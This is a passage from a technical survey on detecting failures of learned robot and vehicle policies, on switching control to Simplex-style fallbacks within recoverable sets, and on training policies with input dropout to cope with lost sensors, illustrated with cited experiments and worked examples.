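The detectors were tested on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs for evaluation, and on two tasks for a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, with 50. To create unfamiliar conditions in simulation, a camera was raised by 10 centimetres partway through each run, as if someone had bumped it. Performance was measured by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that a detector catches and the share of successes that it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector for each test averaged about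 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Those averages overstate how well any single detector would do, because the best one varied from test to test. The logpZO score was the most consistent.

Xu and colleagues also observed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the images. A detector using such scores could miss the loss of a visual cue.

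### Watching what the policy does

A policy in trouble may change its mind repeatedly. Many robot policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses this overlap in a detector called STAC. Suppose a robot plans 16 actions and carries out eight before replanning. The last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. STAC adds up the differences between them:

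η = *D*(*P*₀, *P*₁) + *D*(*P*₁, *P*₂) + … + *D*(*P*ⱼ₋₁, *P*ⱼ),

where each *D* compares two consecutive plans over the moments they share. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

The comparison uses many sampled plans at each step because two single plans can differ harmlessly, such as when one takes a robot to the left of an obstacle and the other to the right. If both routes remain about equally likely from one step to the next, STAC registers little change even though individual samples differ.

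STAC misses failures in which the robot consistently does the wrong thing or stands still. Agia therefore combines it with a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images or video, in a system called Sentinel. The model receives a description of the task, a video of the attempt so far and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. When the robot tried to cover an object that lay outside the positions in its training data, STAC alone caught 44% of failures. Sentinel caught 93%, but its false alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher.

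Agia also tested the detectors on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, using ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 80% | 90% | 9.8 s |
| Video model | 90% | 100% | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 90% | 9.6 s |

With ten runs of each kind, one run changes a figure by ten percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. The 2024 tests used GPT-4o, which took 14 seconds on average to answer. A current model might be faster and more accurate. A delay of several seconds may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled, but not for a car approaching a junction.

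Sampling many plans also takes time. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC with 256 samples, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO. In their simulations, STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished.

### Reading signals inside the network

A policy's internal activity may reveal trouble before its actions do. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads the last layer of a vision-language-action model. If *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ are the internal readings so far, a small network *g* gives each one a number, a function σ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the sum:

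*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ)).

The detector learns to give failed runs higher scores by training on recordings of successful and failed runs. Each recording needs only a label for success or failure, not the time when the run went wrong. In tests, the detector also had to recognise failures on tasks that were not in its training data.

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, so random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Averaged over the simulated benchmarks, this version of SAFE reached an AUROC of 78% on unseen tasks. The best simpler method, which compares internal readings with those from past successes and failures, reached 74%. Using the probabilities that the models gave to their own actions to detect failures yielded only 54% to 62%. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step at run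 time.

The detector learns what counts as failure from its labels, so it can miss dangerous behavior in runs labeled as successes. In Suh and colleagues' trials on a real arm, the robot completed its task in nine of ten attempts with the scene camera blacked out, but in two of those nine it touched something it shouldn't have. A detector trained on task success alone would classify all nine as good runs.

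#### Early warnings in OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for signals in the steps just before a failure. They ran OpenVLA 100 times on five simulated tasks with normal images and 100 times with a black rectangle over part of the view. The rectangle cut success from 57% to 17%. They then trained a *probe*, a simple formula that reads one layer of the network:

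*r* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the layer's activity, rescaled to a standard range, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A high value of *r* should mean that failure is near.

In failed runs, the probe ranked the last 15 steps before a logged failure above other steps with an AUROC of 97%. Another method, which checked whether small changes to the image altered the robot's action, did no better than chance. The policy's internal activity therefore contained signs of trouble that were barely detectable in its actions.

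The 97% AUROC overstates how well the probe would work in use. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so they say the result shows that the probe can separate steps in past runs, not that it can predict new failures. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 69%. Their main analysis tested only how well the probe ranked steps, not whether a live fallback could have used its warnings to prevent a failure.

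The probe also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run with normal images. Warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps, but a run has many steps, and any of them can trigger a false alarm.

### Gathering evidence over time

The more often a detector checks for a change, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm at some point. If the chance is 1% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 steps is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A *sequential test* avoids this by combining the evidence from all the steps and limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

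*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to a learned safety rule called a barrier certificate. The certificate gives each state *x* a danger score *B*(*x*), which is never negative and is at least 1 in any unsafe state. The score must also not rise on average from one step to the next. If that holds everywhere and a run begins with a score of 0.05, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%. But the rule is learned from data and may fail when conditions change.

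The test works like a gambler betting that the rule is wrong:

1. The gambler begins with a stake *M*₀ = 1.
2. Before each step, the monitor chooses the size of the bet, λ, using only what has already happened. It bets more when the danger score has recently been rising.
3. After the step, it multiplies the stake by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in the danger score.
4. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

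If the rule holds, the bets don't gain money on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With α = 10%, the stake must grow tenfold to reach this threshold, which takes 13 steps if the danger score keeps rising and each bet adds 20%. A brief fluctuation has less effect because later losses shrink the stake again.

Cao and colleagues tested the false-alarm limit on a simulated system whose certificate was valid. They set the limit at 5% and ran the system 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting points. The worst starting point produced alarms in 0.9% of its runs.

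The monitor was also tested on π0.5 with faults that rotated the robot's movement commands or pushed its hand. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs left the permitted workspace, compared with 19 when an alarm stopped the robot. None of the runs without faults triggered an alarm.

This test used a monitor setting that was more sensitive early in each run, which weakened the guarantee on false alarms. The nominal limit was 10%, but the proven limit with this setting was about 27%. With the standard threshold, which keeps the 10% limit, the robot left the workspace in 40 runs, sometimes within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The experiment shows that sequential alarms can prevent harm, and that a stricter limit on false alarms delays them. It doesn't show how well the method would detect a lost cue, since none of the faults removed one.

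A monitor could use the same kind of bet to detect a dark traffic light. Suppose a camera detects no lit lamp in 10% of pictures of a working light and 95% of pictures of a dark one. Each picture with no detection is 9.5 times as likely if the light is dark, so the monitor multiplies its stake by 9.5. Each picture with a detection multiplies the stake by 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. Four pictures in a row with no detection raise a stake of 1 above 8,000, which is enough for an alarm even if α is one in 1,000.

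That calculation fails if a branch hides the lamp, because the branch will hide it in the next picture too. The chance of missing a working light is then close to 100%, not 10%, and more pictures from the same place add almost no evidence. The monitor needs a different view, or evidence from how other traffic behaves, before it can justify another large bet.

### Why most alarms may be false

A detector for a rare event can be accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that a cue vanishes in one of every 10,000 encounters, and that a detector catches 99% of losses and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of normal encounters. In a million encounters:

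- The cue vanishes 100 times, and the detector catches 99 of these losses.
- The cue is present 999,900 times, and the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms.

Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms are right, or 9%. In general, if *p* is the probability that the cue has vanished, *d* the share of losses detected and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

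Catching every loss would barely change the share of alarms that are correct, but cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would raise it to about 91%. Adding a second check with the same accuracy, and acting only when both raise an alarm, could raise it to about 99%. This works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently, which two detectors reading the same dirty camera probably won't.

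The robot experiments make detectors look more useful than they would be for rare cue losses, because failures were common in the experiments. In Agia's chair test, ten of the 20 runs failed. Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm, so ten of its 11 alarms were correct. If only one run in 10,000 failed, and Sentinel still caught every failure and raised a false alarm in a tenth of the successful runs, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

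Ten successful runs also can't establish a low false-alarm rate. As with the crossings at dark junctions, that takes a long record without an error. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. If a robot just takes another picture, 1,000 false alarms in a million encounters hardly matter, but the same number matters a great deal if a car stops in traffic each time. A system can therefore use a sensitive detector to trigger a second look and require stronger evidence before it hands control to a fallback.

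### Is an unfamiliar situation a dangerous one?

Critics object that novelty detection can flag changes that don't affect the task and miss the dangerous loss of a cue when that loss looks ordinary. The experiments support both criticisms.

Mahato and Ren changed the colours of the images that OpenVLA received, and none of its 100 runs failed, so an alarm for the new colours would have been useless every time. In another of Agia's tests, robots tried to close a box whose size and proportions differed from those in training, and succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the images were caught every failure, but they also raised an alarm in every successful run. They detected the new boxes, but their alarms did not distinguish the attempts that would fail from those that would succeed. STAC, which compared the robot's plans with each other, caught 99% of the failures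 and raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs.

Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with their real robot. When they set the alarm threshold using only familiar conditions, some detectors flagged nearly every run in which the towel was crumpled or a new colour. They note that many of the successful runs in those conditions were slow or jerky, and so may have deserved a warning. Even if that's true, such a warning doesn't help someone decide whether to let the robot finish or interrupt it.

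Another option is to recalibrate the threshold for each new setting, which made the detectors more accurate in Xu and colleagues' tests. This suits a planned change, such as moving a robot to a different kitchen, because engineers can first record some successful runs there. When a cue vanishes suddenly, they have no recorded runs without it from which to set a new threshold.

SAFE addresses the objection more directly by training a detector on failures, so that it learns to predict failure rather than just detect unfamiliar situations. The detector can still miss kinds of failure that weren't in its training examples. Novelty scores are most useful in those cases, as long as the system's response to an alarm is mild.

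Neither approach is good at detecting a lost cue when the input still looks ordinary. A frozen image from the start of a task may closely resemble many images in the training data. Its novelty score will then be low, and the robot's commands will show no early sign of the fault either. Checking directly whether the image changes as the robot moves is more likely to catch the fault.

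## How can control pass to a fallback in time?

An alarm helps only if the fallback can still work when it takes over. A car that can no longer detect the lane markings needs enough room in its lane to stop, and a walking robot must be upright enough to regain its balance. Engineers therefore work out the states from which the fallback can succeed, and design the system to switch before it leaves them.

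*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system took control of an F-16 in May 2016 and saved its student pilot. The pilot had passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system only had to calculate whether the aircraft could still pull up in time, without diagnosing the pilot.

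### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts: a capable policy that nobody has proved safe, a simpler and better understood *backup controller*, and a switch that selects which of them is in control. Lui Sha set it out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It grew out of earlier work on upgrading industrial control software safely, including *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, presents Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

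*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with a system that sorts a list. The system has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that is not. It runs the fast program under a timer, lets it reorder items but not change them, and checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list.

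There may be no quick way to test whether a command to a moving machine is correct. In Sha's design, the switch therefore accepts any command, good or bad, as long as the backup controller could still stabilise the machine afterwards. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

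Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup controller, that the backup controller runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the design is meant to cover. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system crash can stop both the backup controller and the switch, which removes the protection just when the machine may need it.

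### The recoverable set

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it meets every safety limit. The *recoverable set* is a smaller group of admissible states. If the backup controller takes over while the system is in this set, it keeps the system there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time to avoid a crash.

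Engineers often describe the set with a function *h* of the state *x* that measures the remaining margin. The state is recoverable when *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. For a car at distance *d* from a wall, with speed *v* and braking deceleration *a*,

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*),

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop.

For the backup controller to keep the system inside the set, the margin must not shrink at the edge. If *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, the condition is

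*ḣ*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *h*(*x*) = 0.

A *control barrier function* extends this condition to the whole set. In every recoverable state, the system must have some action *u* available for which

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −γ*h*(*x*),

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. A *safety filter* uses this inequality to change the normal policy's action as little as possible, whereas Simplex replaces the action completely.

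#### Computing the set

The most direct method is to repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state while the system runs. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a known safe state, such as at rest, the current state is recoverable. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this method copes well with changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

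*Reachability analysis* calculates every state that the system could reach, given the uncertainties, instead of a single path. The computer has to enclose each set of possible states in a simpler shape, and the excess builds up from step to step, so the estimate of the recoverable set is cautious. Underestimating this set interrupts the normal policy too early, but overestimating it is worse because control may then pass to the fallback too late.

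In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do the heavy calculation before the system is in use, separately for different ranges of conditions. During operation, the switch assembles the set of recoverable states for the current conditions and can choose between several backup controllers. On a path-following wheeled robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

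### How long a car has without lane markings

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a straight road when the lane markings disappear under snow. Its fallback is to hold the steering straight and brake at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 30/4 = 7.5 seconds and 30²/(2 × 4) = 112.5 metres.

The car's heading is 0.3 degrees off the direction of the lane, so it drifts sideways by 112.5 × sin 0.3° = 0.59 metres as it stops. If it has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, it stays in its lane, provided it brakes soon enough. Each second of delay before braking adds 30 metres of travel and about 0.16 metres of drift.

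| Delay before braking | Distance travelled | Sideways drift | Still in lane? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 112.5 m | 0.59 m | Yes |
| 0.5 s | 127.5 m | 0.67 m | Yes |
| 1 s | 142.5 m | 0.75 m | Yes |
| 1.5 s | 157.5 m | 0.82 m | No |

The whole response has to fit within about 1.3 seconds. If the car takes half a second to confirm that the markings have gone, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, about half a second remains for everything else.

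If *r* is the spare room on the side towards which the car is drifting and θ is the heading error, the margin is

*h* = *r* − (*v*²/2*a*) sin θ.

The margin starts at 0.21 metres and shrinks by 0.16 metres per second while the car drives on. Once the car brakes at the full 4 metres per second squared, the margin stays constant, because the stopping distance falls as fast as the car uses up road. The backup controller therefore only just meets the condition at the edge of the set. A safety filter with γ = 0.5 per second would instead brake at about 1.3 metres per second squared as soon as the markings vanished, and harder as the margin shrank.

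The switch also needs to allow for the time between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the common method of shrinking the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one time step. If the car checks ten times a second, it should start braking while at least 0.016 metres of margin remain.

These results depend heavily on the heading error. At 0.4 degrees, the car has less than a tenth of a second before it must brake. The car measures its heading against the lane markings, so it can't calculate this time limit once they vanish. It must calculate the limit continuously while the markings are visible, then use the last good value.

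Uncertainty about the car's position also reduces the room it can count on. If its position estimate could be off by 0.3 metres, it can count on only 0.5 metres of spare room, and even immediate braking may not keep it in the lane. To be sure of staying in the lane, it would have to be travelling at no more than about 27.6 metres per second (99 km/h) when the markings vanished. Whether the fallback works can therefore depend on the speed set before the markings vanished.

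On a bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car that braked in a straight line for 112.5 metres would end up more than 6 metres off the lane's course, so it needs a fallback that can steer, for example by using a stored map.

### Learning when a humanoid can still recover

A humanoid robot has too many joints and contacts with the ground for its recoverable set to be calculated exactly. Researchers instead run the fallback many times in simulation and train a neural network to predict whether it will succeed. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) count a state as recoverable if the fallback has at least a chosen probability of bringing the robot to a stable standing pose within a time limit, without a fall or forbidden collision. Most ordinary states are easy to classify, so they concentrate their simulations near the set's boundary,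 where the network makes most of its mistakes.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, a study from October 2026, go further in searching for difficult states. Their fallback is a balancing policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They trained the monitor as follows:

1. They ran the balancing policy in simulation and recorded how close the robot came to standing still and upright within three seconds.
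2. They trained one network to predict this result as a danger score, and another to estimate how uncertain the score was.
3. They trained an "explorer" program that shifted the hip joints and pushed the torso, to bring the robot into unfamiliar states that were not clearly hopeless.
4. They ran the balancing policy from those states, added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

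The robot couldn't be placed in random poses, because its body might overlap the ground and corrupt the simulation. After 30 rounds, which took about six hours, the monitor recognised 89% of the recoverable states in a test with hard pushes, up from 67% at the start. It also treats highly uncertain states as unrecoverable and switches to the balancing policy.

#### What happened when the sensors cut out

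Feng and colleagues then tested the switch on a walking robot in simulation, running 4,096 trials per setting. In some tests they degraded the walking policy with heavy sensor noise and blackouts. They also pushed the robot for up to a set time.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without the switch | Falls with the switch | Trials in which it switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and blackouts | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
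| Noise and blackouts | 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |

On walks with noise and blackouts but no pushes, the switch prevented about 70% of falls by interrupting nearly every walk. About two-thirds of the robots would have stayed up without it. Interrupting a robot this often may be reasonable when its sensors are failing, but the robot would get little work done.

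The results don't separate blackouts from noise, so they can't show how well the switch handles a single lost sensor. The paper describes the faults as affecting the walking policy, but doesn't specify whether the balancing policy and the monitor lost the same readings. If those two still had accurate readings, the test shows the value of a fallback with better information than the walking policy had, and a robot whose only motion sensor had failed might do much worse.

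With the longest pushes on the healthy walker, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a highly confident prediction of a fall and the torso hitting the ground. That is the time left to soften a fall the robot probably can't avoid, for instance by bending its knees, and it is too short for a remote helper to do anything. The attempt to recover starts earlier, because the monitor switches to the balancing policy at a much lower danger score.

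### A guarantee that depends on the fallback

In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) assume a fallback that eventually reaches a goal from anywhere, and ask how often a faster learned policy can take control without losing that guarantee. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, uses the learned policy's *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward the policy will collect from the current state.

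CALF-Wrapper stores the best critic value it has accepted so far. If the current value exceeds the stored one by at least a fixed amount ν, the learned policy takes the next step and the current value replaces the stored one. CALF-Wrapper also sometimes picks the learned policy at random, with a probability that decreases over time. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

The proof first limits the number of accepted improvements. Suppose the critic's value starts at −100 and can never exceed 0, and ν is 0.05. Each accepted improvement raises the value by at least 0.05, so there can be at most 2,000 of them. The random steps also run out, because their probabilities add up to a finite number. After the last accepted improvement or random step, the fallback stays in control and reaches the goal from whatever state the system is in. If the fallback succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε from every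 starting state, so does the combination.

This holds even if the critic is inaccurate, as long as it is bounded above. But the fallback must work from every state, and the humanoid's balancing policy doesn't, since it can't recover a robot that has tipped too far. The guarantee also depends on the fallback having the information it needs to choose its actions, so it doesn't apply if the fallback relies on the missing cue.

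Malaniya and colleagues state that CALF-Wrapper doesn't detect or prevent violations of safety limits, so a vehicle could hit a bollard on the way to its parking space and still satisfy the main theorem. The theorem also sets no deadline for reaching the goal. In a simulated task of swinging a pendulum upright, a poorly trained policy never reached the goal on its own. CALF-Wrapper reached it in all 100 trials with a setting that left most steps to the fallback, but in only 12 when the learned policy took most of the steps, because the other trials ended before the fallback had had enough time.

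Combining a good learned policy with a fallback can work better than using either alone. In a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the learned policy alone reached the goal in 92% of trials, with an average reward of −625. The fallback alone reached it in every trial, but its average reward was −763. One setting of CALF-Wrapper, which combines the two, reached the goal in every trial with an average reward of −411.

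### How switching can fail

#### The fallback needs the lost cue

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the standard Simplex design, in which both controllers receive the sensor data. The design protects against bad software but not bad data. If a frozen camera sends both controllers the same outdated image, switching from one to the other changes little. The switch may also misjudge whether the state is recoverable, because it uses the same data.

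A fallback for a lost cue should therefore work without that cue. In the lane example, stopping in a straight line needs only brakes and something to hold the heading, such as a gyroscope. Aircraft designers provide a series of fallbacks, each needing less than the one before. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists the modes of Airbus aircraft from the A320 to the A380 as Normal, Alternate and Direct Law, followed by a mechanical backup. The flight computers provide less automatic protection at each stage, so a fault that rules out one mode need not rule out the next.

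#### Control switches back and forth

Near the edge of the recoverable set, a small fluctuation can trigger the fallback. The fallback moves the system back inside, the normal policy regains control, and the system heads for the edge again. Engineers call this cycle *chattering*. Jäger and colleagues note that it can also occur with safety filters, and that it makes movements jerky and wears out motors. It can also be dangerous, because a system that is stable under either controller alone may become unstable if it switches between them too quickly.

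One remedy is a minimum time between switches, which lets the disturbance from one switch die away before the next. Another is to blend the two controllers' commands, as in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), which aims to avoid sudden transitions. If σ rises from 0 to 1 as danger grows, the blended command is

*u* = (1 − σ)*u*_normal + σ*u*_backup.

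Blending the normal policy's commands with the backup controller's makes the change smoother but harder to prove safe. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, averaging the two commands can send the vehicle straight into it.

#### The fallback starts from the wrong state

A well-tested fallback can still fail if it starts outside the conditions it was designed for. The Cruise robotaxi's pull-over would have been reasonable if nobody had been under the car. Similarly, a humanoid robot's stopping routine may work while the robot is walking but fail in mid-leap.

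Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping policy for the G1 that succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting states. In a separate simulation, they triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of 59 movements, including walks, dances and fights, and failure rates differed sharply between movements. The stop failed in 9 of 510 trials on movements that their danger score rated easier, and in all 30 trials on the hardest.

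The Safe-Stop system therefore doesn't always try to stop the robot when someone presses the emergency stop button. Two networks predict whether the robot can stop, and the system tries only if both predicted that it could at each of the last few checks. Otherwise, it switches to a mode that resists joint movement and lets the robot fall in a more controlled way. Anyone standing nearby needs to know that the robot may collapse when the button is pressed.

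### Returning to normal operation

Hobbs and colleagues call a system *unlatched* if it gives control back as soon as the state is safe again, and *latched* if it keeps the fallback running until a specified condition is met. Feng and colleagues' humanoid is latched because its balancing policy stays in control until the robot is stationary.

Reaching a safe state is not enough reason to resume normal operation if the original problem remains. An aircraft may be level again while its pilot is still unconscious. A car may have stopped safely in its lane, but if snow still covers the markings, it has no better reason to drive on than it had before it stopped. Waymo's cars made this mistake when they stopped for school buses and hand signals but set off too soon.

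Before it resumes, a system should recheck several things:

- *The cue*: readings are arriving again, they change when they should, and they agree with a second source.
- *The other preconditions*: whatever removed the cue may have changed more than the cue. When power returns to a junction, its lights may flash red instead of resuming their usual cycle.
- *The starting state*: the normal policy can cope with the position in which the fallback left the system. A policy trained on moving traffic may have little experience of pulling away from a standstill in a fast lane.
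- *Outstanding instructions*: an officer's order to stop still applies until something cancels it.

A system should need stronger evidence to resume relying on a cue than to keep relying on it, partly because the fault may be intermittent. Suppose a camera's confidence in the lane markings wavers between 55% and 65%. With a single threshold of 60%, control could switch back and forth several times in a few seconds. If the car stops using the markings below 60% and resumes only after three seconds above 90%, it switches once. In CALF-Wrapper, the threshold rises with use, because each accepted improvement raises the value that the critic's estimate must exceed.

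The trade-off also changes once the system has stopped. In the dark junction example, a wrong crossing carries a penalty of 1,000 and a stop carries a penalty of 5, so a moving car should stop if the chance of error exceeds 0.5%. Once the car has stopped, it has already incurred the 5, and waiting adds only 0.05 per second. If another ten seconds of observation would resolve the uncertainty, waiting would add 0.5, so the car should set off at once only if the chance of error is below 0.05% (0.5/1,000). That is a tenth of the threshold for a moving car, although a wrong crossing is just as dangerous.

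The calculation can favour an earlier return when waiting does more harm. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, the penalty for each second of waiting may be far higher than 0.05. The car could then move at walking pace to the nearest place where it can pull aside, which requires much less confidence in the lane markings than driving at 108 km/h. At 2 metres per second, it can stop within half a metre if it brakes at the same rate.

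## Can a system be trained to cope with a missing cue?

Training can prepare a policy to work without a cue if its other inputs, or its memory of the cue, still provide enough information to act on. A legged robot can learn to feel its way up stairs with its camera covered. But training can't enable it to judge the width of a gap it can't see, so the best response it can learn in that case is to stop.

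### Removing inputs at random

*Input dropout* is a training method that randomly blanks out some of a policy's inputs so that the policy gets practice acting without them. Researchers also call it sensor dropout or modality dropout, where a modality is one kind of input, such as images or joint readings.

Suppose a policy learns from demonstrations, each consisting of an observation *o* and an expert's action *a*. With dropout, training minimises the average of

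*L*(π(*m* ⊙ *o*, *m*), *a*)

over the demonstrations and over random masks *m*. A mask has a 1 for each input that stays and a 0 for each that goes. The term *m* ⊙ *o* is the observation with those inputs blanked out, and *L* measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. A policy that relies entirely on one input scores badly whenever the mask removes it.

Engineers choose how often each mask comes up. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (2026), which uses cameras and other sensors to aim radio beams, describes a simple scheme that leaves every input intact with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise removes exactly one of the *N* inputs. With *p* = 0.3 and three sensors, each sensor is missing from 10% of the examples, but the model is never trained with two missing. A second scheme adds partly degraded inputs and mixtures of faults.

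The mask appears twice in the formula because the policy also receives it as an input, like the flags in Jiang and colleagues' method. The blank value is usually zero, which may also be a genuine reading. Suppose a speed reading is missing from 10% of training examples, and the car is stationary in 5% of the rest. The probability that a zero is a missing reading is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. Without the mask, the policy must choose one action for both cases. In use, the system has to set the mask correctly, which is harder when a camera freezes than when it sends nothing.

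Dropout training can help a lot when the remaining inputs overlap with the lost ones. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), a system detected events using eight sensors. When four failed, dropout training raised its AUROC from 74% to 98%, without reducing performance when all eight worked. When seven failed, the score rose only from 54% to 59%, little better than guessing.

### Cars and robot arms that lose a sensor

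Driving systems often combine cameras with lidar, so engineers can remove either and measure how well the system still works. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a system that locates objects around a car in three dimensions, trained with a dropout rate of 15%. Without cameras, it kept 85.2% of its normal mean average precision, a score for how completely and accurately it finds objects. Without lidar, it kept 67.3%, probably because cameras measure distance less precisely. Both percentages are relative to the same system with every sensor working, so they don't measure how much dropout contributed. An average over all objects also doesn't show whether the system would still detect a particular pedestrian in front of the car.

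Controlling a machine is a harder test than recognising objects, because each mistake changes what the policy sees next. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026), Shikada, Osamura and colleagues compared three ways of training a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as standing up a bottle and pulling out a plug. To test vision loss, they used software to blank out all three cameras for a random 10% of the robot's plans, each a short sequence of actions.

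| Training | Successes with cameras working | Successes with vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Targeted dropout removes whichever input the policy currently depends on most. Shikada and colleagues estimated this from the network's attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each part of its input. If *p* is the list of shares for images, language and motor currents, training also minimises

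*L*_task − λ*H*(*p*),

where *H* is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. This second term makes it costly for the policy to rely on one input alone.

The experiment doesn't establish that choosing the target caused the improvement, because the random version also lacked the entropy term, which had already balanced the three shares before any dropout began. The robot also attempted each task only five times per condition. With targeted dropout, it unplugged the socket five times without reliable vision and three times with it, a difference presumably due to chance. It never closed a zipper, while the ordinary policy did so in three of five attempts with its cameras working. Shikada and colleagues suggest that weaker dependence on vision may have made precise grasping harder, but they couldn't confirm it.

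### Acting from memory

A policy can also act on what it remembers of a cue, but how long that memory is reliable depends on what the system saw before the cue vanished. Suppose a car sees a green light, and then a lorry hides it. The light stays green for 30 seconds at a time, and the car doesn't know when it last changed, so the chance that it has changed *t* seconds after the car last saw it is *t*/30. In the earlier example of a hidden light, crossing was worthwhile only if the probability of green exceeded about 99%, so the car can rely on its memory for only 0.3 seconds. If the car had seen the light turn green two seconds before the lorry arrived, it could rely on its memory for almost 28 seconds.

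Learned policies usually keep such a memory in a *recurrent network*, which updates a list of numbers *h* at every step:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ).

When the mask marks a cue as missing, the network can keep its old estimate and adjust it for the robot's own movement. The formula doesn't make the estimate less certain as time passes, so the network has to learn to lower its certainty from training examples in which the cue disappears for different lengths of time.

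*ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) uses memory to help a car that briefly loses its camera, its lidar or both. It predicts the missing sensor's features from earlier ones, and can be added to an existing object detector without retraining. It improved several detectors in tests. But if both sensors go blank, predictions from past data can't include a pedestrian who steps out afterwards. The off-road driving policy in *MAMMOTH* (2026) also uses past observations, and is designed to plan from whichever sensors remain.

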